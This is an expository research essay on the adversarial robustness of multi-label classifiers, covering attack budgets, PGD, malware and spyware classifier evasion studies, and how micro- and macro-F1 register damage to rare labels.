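# Adversarial robustness of multi-label classifiers and its effect on rare labels

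## Multi-label classifiers, adversarial perturbations and F1 scores

A multi-label classifier is a machine-learning model that makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each of several labels for a single input. For example, it can label a photograph as showing both a car and a pedestrian. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause classification errors. Because all the decisions depend on the same input, one perturbation can make many of them wrong at once. A common claim is that rare labels, those with few training examples, are affected most.

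*Curiosity Meets Cooperation* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a city street photograph to show how unevenly labels occur. Cars, pedestrians and traffic lights appear constantly, while power poles and aerial work platforms (lifts that raise workers into the air) hardly ever appear. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) uses 966 phone apps that spy on their victims, intercepted by a security vendor's mobile antivirus service. Sixteen labels cover the kinds of surveillance an app can perform, including recording calls, logging key presses, tracking location and opening the camera remotely.

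### From scores to labels

The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. For the apps, Yang and Zhang's team used word statistics from the app-store description and a record of which phone services the app accesses. The model computes a score $f_j(x)$ for each of the $m$ labels, and the classifier reports label $j$ if that score reaches a threshold $t_j$.

Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, give typical thresholds of 0 for a linear model and 0.5 for a neural network that ends in a sigmoid layer, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. Designers can use one threshold for all labels or set one for each. A label's margin is the distance between its score and its threshold.

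Suppose the street photograph scores 0.97 for "car", 0.81 for "pedestrian", 0.55 for "traffic light", 0.46 for "power pole" and 0.08 for "aerial work platform", with a threshold of 0.5. The classifier reports the first three. Raising the power pole's score by 0.04 would add a fourth label, while removing the car would take a drop of more than 0.47. (These numbers are invented. Whether rare labels really do sit closer to their thresholds is something only measurement can settle.)

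Unlike a multi-label classifier, a multi-class classifier must choose exactly one class. Its last layer is usually a softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1, so one class's score can rise only if others fall. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* that an attacker of a multi-class classifier usually needs to consider only the top-scoring class. A multi-label classifier with $m$ labels has $2^m$ possible answers, including the empty one. Sixteen surveillance labels allow 65,536 combinations, any of which could matter to an attacker.

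### Uneven labels that occur together

Most street scenes contain a car but few contain an aerial work platform, so label frequencies in a dataset of photographs are uneven. Xiao and colleagues split labels by frequency into a small "head" of common labels and a long "tail" of rare ones. In *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) separately treat the imbalance within each label, in which inputs without the label greatly outnumber inputs with it. The surveillance apps have an average of 2.07 labels each, out of 16, so about 87% of the correct answers are "no". Training normally reduces the total error over all labels, and common labels contribute most of that error, so a rare label has little influence on the model's decision boundaries.

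Labels also occur together, because some objects appear in the same scenes and some app functions serve the same purpose. An app written to spy on someone usually uses several phone services to do so, and therefore gets several labels. In images, the surroundings also help identify an object. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a board, which is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and a skateboard in a street.

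The simplest multi-label design, binary relevance, ignores relationships between labels. *Deep Learning for Multi-Label Learning* (Tarekegn, Ullah and Cheikh, 2024) describes it as one independent yes-or-no problem per label. Many later designs use these relationships, for instance by passing information along a graph of labels that often co-occur. This improves accuracy, but a model that relies on context can miss an object in an unusual setting, or report one because the objects that usually appear with it are there. Co-occurrence also makes it harder to compensate for rare labels by showing the model more copies of the rare examples, because every extra photograph of a power pole probably adds more cars to the training data too.

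*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) links the use of label correlations to better accuracy on clean inputs and also to attacks that spread from one label to others. This spread helps an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible, but it makes it harder to change one label without affecting the rest, a difficulty that Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *MLA-CoE*.

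### Perturbations, budgets and access

Song and colleagues set three conditions for an adversarial example $x^* = x + r$. It must lie close to the original $x$, it must have the same true labels as $x$, and the classifier must get at least one of those labels wrong. The second condition rules out changes such as painting the power pole out of the photograph, because the classifier would then be right to drop the label.

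The attack budget $\varepsilon$ defines how close the altered input must stay to the original. It is the maximum size of the perturbation $r$ in a stated measure, so that $\|r\| \le \varepsilon$. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. For software, researchers may instead count how many features change. Budgets in different measures are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues resize each picture to 448 by 448 pixels, which in colour makes 602,112 numbers, and an L∞ budget lets the attacker shift every one of them by up to $\varepsilon$.

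Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, because finding a good perturbation by trial and error would be impractical with so many input numbers. The loss is a single number, also used in training, that grows as the model's scores move away from the correct answers. Its gradient with respect to the input lists how fast the loss would change if each input number alone moved slightly. The attacker uses this to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

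Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this push many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test of robustness. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original input, usually with a small random change inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every input number a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
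4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed input (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\text{sgn}$ for the sign of each entry,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

To target a particular set of labels $y^*$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $y^*$ and takes steps that reduce the loss. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one large step. Liu and colleagues compared nine attacks on multi-label image models and found that the iterative attacks did significantly better than the one-step attacks. However, a harmful perturbation may exist within the budget even if PGD fails to find one. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof covering every allowed perturbation, can rule this out.

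PGD needs white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, which sometimes include the scores. In the hardest case, the outputs are only the final labels, so the attacker can't distinguish a perturbation that brings a label almost to its threshold from one that does nothing. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues use a separately trained object detector to find the object to hide, blur that region until the label disappears, and then search for a smaller change that still keeps the label from returning. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also assumes the attacker sees only labels, and adds 50 victim texts as auxiliary data.

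The attacker's access to a model can change its measured robustness considerably. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR10, a collection of small single-label images. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker black-box attacks, including ones prepared on a different network. A robustness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker's perturbation budget and level of access.

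### What the attacker wants

A hiding attack makes the classifier drop a label that is present. Yang and colleagues describe spyware makers who alter an app slightly to hide labels such as call recording, while leaving the GPS-tracking label in place so that the app passes for a parental-control tool. Song and colleagues formalize the attack with two sets of labels, $A$ to change and $B$ to hold fixed, and look for the smallest perturbation $r$ that does both. An attack with a large $B$ will generally need a bigger perturbation than one that ignores changes to other labels.

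A showing attack makes the classifier output a label for something absent from the image, such as an aerial work platform in an empty street. Liu and colleagues tried to make image classifiers output as many labels as possible. With some combinations of attack, model and dataset, they got the classifier to output every label in the dataset for a single image.

The literature names several types of attack on multi-label classifiers. "Hiding single" removes one label from the prediction, "hiding all" removes every label, and "reduction" removes the same chosen label from the predictions for many inputs. "Augmentation" adds a chosen label. "Extreme" tries to reverse the classifier's decision on every label.

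Other attackers have no particular label in mind. "Untargeted" is a slippery word here, because under Song and colleagues' definition a single wrong label is enough for success. Yang and colleagues study something more ambitious, an attack that makes as many decisions wrong as the budget permits. For one input with true labels $y_j$, coded as +1 for present and −1 for absent, that number is

$$C(x) = \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_j \ne \hat{y}_j(x+r)\,\right],$$

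where $\hat{y}_j$ is the classifier's decision on label $j$ and the bracket counts 1 for each wrong one. Its average over inputs is the classifier's attackability.

Increasing the total loss alone is a poor way to reach this maximum. Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline, and it flipped fewer labels than their method because much of the effort went into pushing already wrong decisions further from the threshold. The text-attack work aims instead to minimize the overlap between the old and new label sets, which rewards removing the original labels but not adding false ones. Two attacks described as "untargeted" can therefore cause quite different errors.

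### Counting the errors: F1, micro-F1 and macro-F1

For a label such as "power pole", a true positive (TP) is a test photograph with a power pole that the classifier detects. A false positive (FP) is a photograph without a power pole in which the classifier reports one, and a false negative (FN) is a photograph with a power pole that the classifier misses. If the classifier's original decision was correct, a successful showing attack creates a false positive, and a successful hiding attack turns a true positive into a false negative.

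Precision is the share of reports that are correct, $TP/(TP+FP)$. Recall is the share of actual power poles that the classifier finds, $TP/(TP+FN)$. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it directly in terms of the counts:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The F1 formula excludes correct "no" answers, which is why it is used for rare labels. A classifier that never reported surveillance would get about 87% of the decisions on the spy apps right, but its F1 would be 0.

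With $m$ labels there are two usual ways to reach a single score. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all labels first:

$$F1_{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_j TP_j}{2\sum_j TP_j + \sum_j FP_j + \sum_j FN_j}.$$

Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and takes the plain average:

$$F1_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F1_j.$$

Micro-F1 pools the counts from all labels, so common labels dominate it, while macro-F1 averages the labels' F1 scores with equal weight. For example, if "car" has 900 true positives, 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, and "power pole" has 10, 5 and 15, their F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.50. Micro-F1 is then 0.94, almost the same as the score for "car", and macro-F1 is 0.72.

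Published macro-F1 scores are not always comparable, because some authors use the name for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. In single-choice classification, micro-F1 equals accuracy, as Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Every mistake there is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Multi-label errors do not have to come in such pairs, so multi-label micro-F1 cannot be read as accuracy.

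Macro-F1 is often well below micro-F1 even without an attack. Yang and colleagues' app classifier had a micro-F1 of 0.76 and a macro-F1 of 0.66 on unperturbed test data. On Planet, a set of satellite images with 17 labels for weather and land cover, one of their neural networks had a micro-F1 of 0.82 and a macro-F1 of 0.36. A gap that wide means labels with few actual and predicted positives were, on the whole, already classified poorly.

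Whether adversarial perturbations lower F1 most on rare labels depends partly on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. A label that starts at 0.2 can lose at most 0.2 points, even if that is its whole score. If rare labels do lose the most, scarce training data might have left them with small margins, or an attack on a common label might also change the predictions for rarer labels that occur with it. It is also possible that the classifier is no weaker on rare labels, and that their F1 falls further only because a few errors change the score more when a label has few examples.

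## How attack budgets are set for images, malware and text

For photographs, researchers choose an attack budget ε small enough that a person would still give the altered picture the same labels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test against and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

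### What each norm permits

For a perturbation $r$ with entries $r_i$, the L∞ norm, the L2 norm and the count of changed numbers, known as the L0 norm, are

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad \|r\|_0 = \text{the number of entries with } r_i \neq 0.$$

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker has little reason to leave any pixel value unchanged, so the attack adds faint noise to the whole image.

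An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes to $\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the change to one value uses four times as much of that total, but an attacker can still make a large change in one place by leaving the rest of the picture nearly untouched. According to van Thiel's *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, this should help the attacker because the perturbation can concentrate on the objects and skip the borders and corners.

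Under an L0 budget, each changed number may move across the whole range, so a few pixels can turn from black to white. Some benchmarks also use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

### Converting one budget into another

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, three for each pixel. An ordinary image file stores each number as one of 256 levels. If the classifier's inputs are scaled to run from −1 to 1, a change of one level is a step of 2/255, or about 0.0078.

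If the attacker spreads an L2 budget of 1 evenly, each number moves by $1/\sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 0.0019$, which is about a quarter of one grey level. An L∞ budget of 8/255 of the range is far more generous. It lets every number move by 8 grey levels, or 0.063, and a perturbation that does so has an L2 size of

$$\frac{16}{255} \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32.$$

An L2 budget of that size, though, would let the attacker turn 88 pixels from black to white, a patch of roughly 9 by 9, whereas the L∞ budget limits the change in each pixel to 8 grey levels.

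The L2 size of the same faint noise also depends on the image size and the scale of the values. For a change of 8 grey levels in every number, it works out as follows:

| Image size | Numbers in the image | L2 size, values from 0 to 1 | L2 size, values from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 16.2 | 32.5 |
| 448 × 448 | 602,112 | 24.3 | 48.7 |

Standard benchmark budgets don't match across norms. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones for pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, they are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. A change within the L∞ budget can therefore have an L2 size more than three times the L2 budget. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the budgets are 4/255 in L∞ and 3.0 in L2. ImageNet's L2 budget is six times CIFAR-10's, but when spread evenly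 over an image of the common 224 by 224 size, it changes each pixel value slightly less, by about 2.0 grey levels compared with 2.3 for CIFAR-10.

The conversion above uses the most extreme L∞ perturbation, in which every number moves by the full ε. Van Thiel matches volumes instead. The perturbations within an L∞ budget fill a high-dimensional cube and those within an L2 budget fill a ball, so he finds the ball with the same volume as the cube. For a 448 by 448 image, its radius is about 376 times the L∞ limit, compared with 776 times in the extreme case, so two reasonable conversions differ by a factor of about two. In his test on one photograph, a perturbation with an L2 size of 9 flipped 52 labels and one with the equivalent L∞ size of 0.024 flipped 42, but the L2 perturbation left much more obvious marks.

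Even with the norm and scale fixed, ε doesn't determine how much damage an attack will do. Van Thiel attacked the same network design trained on two photograph collections: MS-COCO, which has 80 labels for everyday objects, and NUS-WIDE, which has 81 labels including scenes and events. With an L∞ budget of 0.006, the standard attack flipped an average of 41.7 labels on MS-COCO, but with 0.007 it flipped only 8.5 on NUS-WIDE. On a second design, Query2Label, it flipped 9.2 labels on MS-COCO at 0.006. Equal values of ε therefore don't guarantee equally damaging attacks across norms, scalings, image sizes, datasets or models. The same caution applies to the budgets that Yang and colleagues use for spyware apps, photographs and satellite images.

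### Spending a small budget on many labels

With many labels to attack, the attacker also has to decide how to divide the budget among them. Van Thiel argues that the obvious approach, pushing every label towards the wrong answer at once, wastes much of a small budget because many labels move a long way and still stop short of the threshold. In one MS-COCO example with ε = 0.02, 14 of the 80 labels ended up with confidence scores between 0.4 and 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and none of them flipped.

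For example, an attacker may have enough budget to flip either of two labels alone, but not both. An attack that targets both moves the input toward the point where the two decision boundaries meet, and can reach the budget limit before crossing either boundary, leaving both labels unchanged.

The loss function makes this worse. At each step, the attack combines the directions that would change each label, weighted by the slope of the loss at that label's current score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an absent label with confidence $c$ gets a weight of $1-c$ when the attacker is trying to make it appear. A label at 0.02, which the attack has almost no chance of adding, gets a weight of 0.98, while a label at 0.45, which it is close to adding, gets 0.55. Van Thiel's alternative loss is linear in the confidence, which gives a weight of $c(1-c)$. The label at 0.45 then counts about 13 times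 as much as the one at 0.02.

He builds two remedies on this idea. The first, SLAM, mixes the two losses:

$$L_{\text{SLAM}} = pq\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + (1-pq)\,L_{\text{linear}}.$$

Here $p$ is the estimated share of labels that the budget can flip, and $q$ caps the influence of cross-entropy. A small budget makes $p$ small, so the attack concentrates on labels near their thresholds. The second remedy, CLASS, targets only a subset of labels, chosen in advance. It favours labels close to the threshold and can also favour labels whose scores tend to rise and fall together. In his tests, the number of flips peaked at about 0.6 times the number of targets, so CLASS targets roughly 1.7 labels per expected flip.

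The largest gain came on MS-COCO with ε = 0.001, where the standard attack flipped 4.3 labels on average, SLAM 7.0 and CLASS 10.0. The paper's headline improvement of 131% comes from this result. However, on van Thiel's scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is only a quarter of a grey level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away. At 0.006, or one and a half grey levels, CLASS led by only 44.1 flips to 41.7. At 0.031, about 8 grey levels, the standard attack flipped nearly all 80 labels, which left little room for improvement.

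The gains persisted at larger budgets on a more resistant model. For Query2Label on NUS-WIDE, SLAM raised the count from 7.1 to 11.5 at ε = 0.011 and from 20.9 to 27.7 at ε = 0.046 (about 12 grey levels). Whether a budget is "small" depends on the classifier. I think the argument is sound, but the headline number is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice.

The attacker's loss function matters for rare labels because it partly determines which labels flip first. Van Thiel found that classifiers gave labels absent from an image higher confidence if those labels were common in the training data, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.72 across four combinations of model and dataset. In three of the four, absent labels with higher confidence were also easier to add. An attack that targets the labels closest to their thresholds would then tend to add common labels before rare ones, the reverse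 of the usual claim. However, he doesn't report a direct correlation between frequency and attack success, and the other two correlations don't guarantee one. For labels that were present, he found no significant link between frequency and confidence.

### Counting changed features in malware

Malware classifiers often work with yes-or-no features. DREBIN, a widely used way of describing Android apps, uses 1 or 0 to record whether an app requests a given permission, calls a given system function and so on. An L∞ budget is useless for such features because every flip changes a feature by exactly 1, so a budget below 1 allows no flips and a budget of 1 allows any number. The L0 norm counts the flipped features, which makes it the natural choice, and Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, call it the standard bound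 for binary features. Ten flipped features have an L0 size of 10 and an L2 size of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

Features with numerical values raise a different problem. EMBER, a public benchmark for Windows malware, describes each file with 2,381 features, including its size, byte frequencies and the properties of its sections. The same ε can be trivial for one feature and absurd for another, and some features can't change at all without breaking the program. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit with

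$$\|\Omega r\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ sets a separate allowance for each feature or takes account of features that vary together. They trained classifiers on both kinds of perturbation, matched to have about the same average L2 size, and tested them on altered Windows files. The classifiers trained with non-uniform limits resisted the attacks better in every comparison.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, show how few feature changes an attacker may need. Their σ-binary attack looks for the fewest yes-or-no features to change so that a detector labels a malicious app harmless. They tested it with full knowledge of one undefended neural network and seven defended ones, all using DREBIN's 10,000 most frequent features. Four of the defences add a second model that flags suspicious inputs.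 The other three use adversarial training, which means training on perturbed examples, and one of these, PAD-SMA, also has a second model.

| Classifier | Success with at most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Four defences with a second model only | 91.2–97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
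| AT-MaxMA | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |

Attacks with ten changes or fewer succeed over 90% of the time against the undefended network and the four defences without adversarial training. Of the two best defences, AT-MaxMA is clearly better at 10 and 50 changes, while PAD-SMA is slightly better with no limit on changes.

These detectors make a single decision, malicious or harmless. The results show that a malware classifier's decision can depend on a handful of features, so a multi-label malware classifier could plausibly have the same weakness. The results can't show whether rare labels take fewer changes to attack than common ones.

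### From changed features to a working program

The σ-binary evaluation used feature-space attacks, which change the numbers fed to the classifier without producing an altered app. This hardly matters for a photograph, because its features are pixels and the altered pixels can be saved as a picture. With software, there is generally no way to turn a list of features back into a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

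They set out four things that an attack on a real program has to specify:

- the kinds of change the attacker is able to make
- the behaviour that the program must keep
- how the result will look to a human analyst
- which routine clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, it must survive

The requirement to preserve an app's behaviour most directly limits attacks that try to hide spyware labels. If the modified app no longer records calls, the "call recording" label no longer applies, so the attack has not hidden a correct label.

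Changing a real program also introduces what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Adding working code to obtain one feature usually brings in others the attacker did not choose, which may help or hurt the attack. This is why they consider a cap on changed features less relevant for real programs. A user will not notice that 200 entries in a feature list have changed if the app still works. In experiments using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, they produced working altered apps that evaded both a DREBIN classifier and a hardened version of it, typically within minutes.

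A feature-space result at a budget of 10 can understate or overstate a malware classifier's robustness. The attack may rely on combinations of features that no working program could have, and the budget excludes real programs that differ from the original in hundreds of features.

Some researchers make their feature-space attacks respect known rules, such as that certain features can only be added. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) acknowledges that even these constrained attacks cannot guarantee that a real malware file matches the altered features. An attack that keeps the program working can still be unrealistic if it depends on additions that defenders can filter out before classification, as Bostani and colleagues point out.

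Their experiments also suggest that an attacker with full knowledge is not always the most dangerous. They trained a neural network on examples from a realistic attack that assumes full knowledge of the classifier. It then had 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack, but only 0.3% against another realistic attack that assumes no knowledge. The two attacks change programs in different ways, and the kind of change mattered more than what the attacker knew.

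### Word changes and query limits

Text has a similar problem because language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and a small change to those numbers usually doesn't produce another word's list. Text attacks therefore tend to use a word-change rate, which is an L0 budget expressed as a share: the number of words replaced, added or deleted divided by the length of the text. A rate of 10% allows 2 changes in a 20-word message and 50 in a 500-word article, so the rate controls the number of changes much less finely in short texts.

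A low rate of changed words doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning. Deleting "not" from a long review changes one word and may reverse the verdict. Researchers often add a second test to check the meaning, such as an automatic similarity score or a panel of readers. When a text has several labels, the test has to confirm that each one still applies.

Black-box attacks also have a budget for the number of queries the attacker may send to the model. Carlini and colleagues treat limited queries as one of the degrees of black-box access. The limit matters because estimating a gradient from outside the model takes many queries. The simplest method changes one input number at a time and measures the effect on the scores. This takes more than 268,000 queries for a single gradient on the 299 by 299 image above, or over seven hours at ten queries a second. Practical attacks use fewer queries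 by changing many numbers together or searching in random directions, but they lose some precision.

If the model returns a score for every label, each query helps to estimate the gradients for all the labels, so attacking more labels doesn't necessarily take more queries. Attacks that see only the final labels get much less information from each query. Papers on white-box attacks also use the word "queries", but usually for passes through the network, either forward to compute scores or backward to compute gradients. A budget of 1,000 such passes doesn't show what an attacker who can only submit inputs could do with 1,000 submissions.

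### Comparing attacks fairly

Because rankings can change with ε, a comparison should show results over a whole range of budgets. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on input $x$, the robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{the share of inputs with } d(x) > \varepsilon.$$

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that measuring robustness at a single attack budget ε misses properties needed for a reliable comparison. Scionis and colleagues varied ε for 20 defended CIFAR-10 models tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found that 17 of the models moved at least five places in the ranking under L2.

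For a multi-label classifier, "wrong" needs a definition before anyone can draw the curve. One could plot the average number of flipped labels, micro-F1 or macro-F1 against ε. One could also define $d_j(x)$ as the smallest perturbation that flips label $j$ and draw a separate curve for each label, which would allow a direct comparison of rare and common labels. (Some mathematical work avoids choosing ε altogether by computing an attackability score that needs no budget.)

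The curves are comparable only if the inputs are scaled the same way. A paper should state the norm, the range of input values and the image size. For photographs, it helps to also give the L∞ limit in grey levels. For malware, a paper should instead state which features the attack can change and in which direction.

Evaluations can also usefully report both the success rate at a fixed budget and the median smallest perturbation that succeeds. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which maximize damage within a budget ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that works. The success rate measures how often an attacker with a given budget succeeds, but it depends heavily on the chosen ε. The median doesn't require a choice of ε, but it can hide a group of very fragile inputs. If rare labels make up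 most of that group, the median over all labels would barely reflect their fragility.

An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with how often the classifier misses unaltered inputs. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report that 98.35% of the altered Windows malware in their set sorted by family evaded a classifier trained on EMBER data. However, the classifier had caught only 42.1% of the source files before they were altered, so most of them already evaded it without an attack. Success rates for rare labels are especially easy to misread in this way, since classifiers often miss those labels on unperturbed inputs.

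All of these measurements depend on a competent attack, since a weak one overestimates $d(x)$ and makes the classifier look robust. On one defended model for handwritten digits, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median L2 perturbation of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for an established older attack. Results also depend on the software. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come to the best known result at every budget, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They give every attack the same number of passes through the network, since otherwise a slow attack can score higher by making more attempts. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a second curve that plots accuracy against the number of attack steps. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the attack needed more steps.

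Carlini and colleagues also advise researchers to check that an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds almost every time, because an attacker who can replace the whole image can change the model's answer. Against a multi-label classifier, such an attack should succeed on any single label that the model reports for some inputs but not others, though perhaps not on every combination of labels.

PAD-SMA, the malware defence in the table above, shows why the check is useful. In an earlier evaluation, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes had success rates below 16.55%. The defence could have been very strong, since malware attackers can't replace the whole input, but the low rates were also a sign that the attacks might be failing. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then reached a 94.56% success rate with σ-binary.

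## What micro-F1 and macro-F1 can show about rare labels

An attack can lower macro-F1 much more than micro-F1 even when every label is equally easy to flip, because F1 depends on how common a label is. Such a gap therefore doesn't by itself show that rare labels are easier to attack.

### How each average weights a rare label

Lipton and colleagues show algebraically that performance on rare labels has little effect on micro-F1. For example, on 1,000 inputs, a classifier might have 450 true positives, 50 false positives and 50 false negatives for a common label, while a rare label has only 10 positives. If the classifier finds all ten with no false positives, micro-F1 is 0.90 and macro-F1 is 0.95. If it misses all ten, again with no false positives, micro-F1 drops only to 0.89, but macro-F1 drops to 0.45.

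An attack that hides a rare label barely affects micro-F1, but one that makes the label appear everywhere can lower it substantially. If the classifier reported the rare label for all 1,000 inputs, it would add 990 false positives to the pool, and micro-F1 would fall to 0.46.

Lipton's team argue that macro-F1 gives rare labels more weight in practice, although it is supposed to treat labels equally. Their argument starts with a classifier that has no information about the inputs and predicts the label for all of them. If a share $b$ of the inputs have the label, its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. That is 0.67 for a label present in half the inputs and 0.18 for one present in a tenth, so macro-F1 over the two is 0.42. Perfect predictions on the rarer label would raise macro-F1 to about 0.83, but perfect predictions on the more common one would raise it only to 0.59. Conversely, an attack that makes a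 perfect classifier predict both labels for every input lowers F1 by 0.82 on the rarer label and by 0.33 on the more common one.

The averages also call for different thresholds. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that inputs scoring 0.3 really have the label 30% of the time. The threshold that maximizes a label's F1 is then half the best F1 the classifier can reach on it. For a label the classifier knows nothing about, every input gets the same score, and the only choice left is how many inputs to report. With $a$ true positives available and $c$ inputs reported, the expected F1 is

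$$\frac{2cb}{a+c},$$

which keeps rising as $c$ grows. The best policy for macro-F1 is therefore to report the label for everything. For micro-F1, if the label is rare, the best policy is never to report it.

Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. With thresholds tuned for macro-F1, their system gave several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002, compared with 0.458 for "Humans". This leaves fewer documents to which a showing attack could add "Platypus" than tuning for micro-F1 would. The effect of an attack on a rare label therefore depends partly on how the thresholds are set after training.

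Chance also affects the choice of threshold, because designers usually choose one by testing candidates on a sample. For an uninformative classifier, the search has a fixed chance of picking a very high threshold unless the sample exceeds roughly $(1-b)/b^2$ examples, where $b$ is the fraction of inputs with the label. This is 9,900 examples for a label present in 1% of inputs, and about a million for one present in 0.1%.

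### The same attack on a common and a rare label

Suppose 1,000 inputs include 500 with the common label and 10 with the rare one, and the classifier starts with an F1 of 0.90 on both. An attack then reverses 10% of all decisions on each label, spread evenly over right and wrong ones. (The fractions below are averages.)

| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | F1 |
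|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common label, before | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Common label, after | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 | 0.82 |
| Rare label, before | 9 | 1 | 1 | 989 | 0.90 |
| Rare label, after | 8.2 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 890.2 | 0.14 |

The classifier still finds 82% of the true cases of each label. But the rare label had 989 correct "no" answers, and reversing a tenth of them creates about 99 new false positives, roughly ten times the label's 10 true cases. Micro-F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and macro-F1 from 0.90 to 0.48, even though both labels were equally easy to flip.

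The rare label also accounts for nearly half of the fall in micro-F1. If the attack had affected only the common label, micro-F1 would have fallen no further than 0.82.

A little algebra shows where the gap comes from. Let $t$ be recall, $u$ the false-positive rate (the share of inputs without the label for which the classifier reports it anyway) and $\pi$ the label's prevalence, meaning the share of inputs that have it. Then

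$$F1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + u\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}.$$

The fraction $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 1 for the common label and 99 for the rare one, so each percentage point of false-positive rate adds 99 times as much to the rare label's denominator. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses an equivalent formula to show that F1 can fall as prevalence falls, even when the false-positive rate also falls. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) lowered prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001 while keeping recall at 0.8 and the false-positive rate at 0.1, and F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016.

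### Hiding, showing and the size of the attack

If the attack only hides labels, removing 10% of the classifier's positive predictions, the common label keeps 405 true positives and 45 false positives and has 95 false negatives. The rare label's counts are 8.1, 0.9 and 1.9, in the same proportions. Each label's F1 therefore falls to 0.85, as do micro-F1 and macro-F1.

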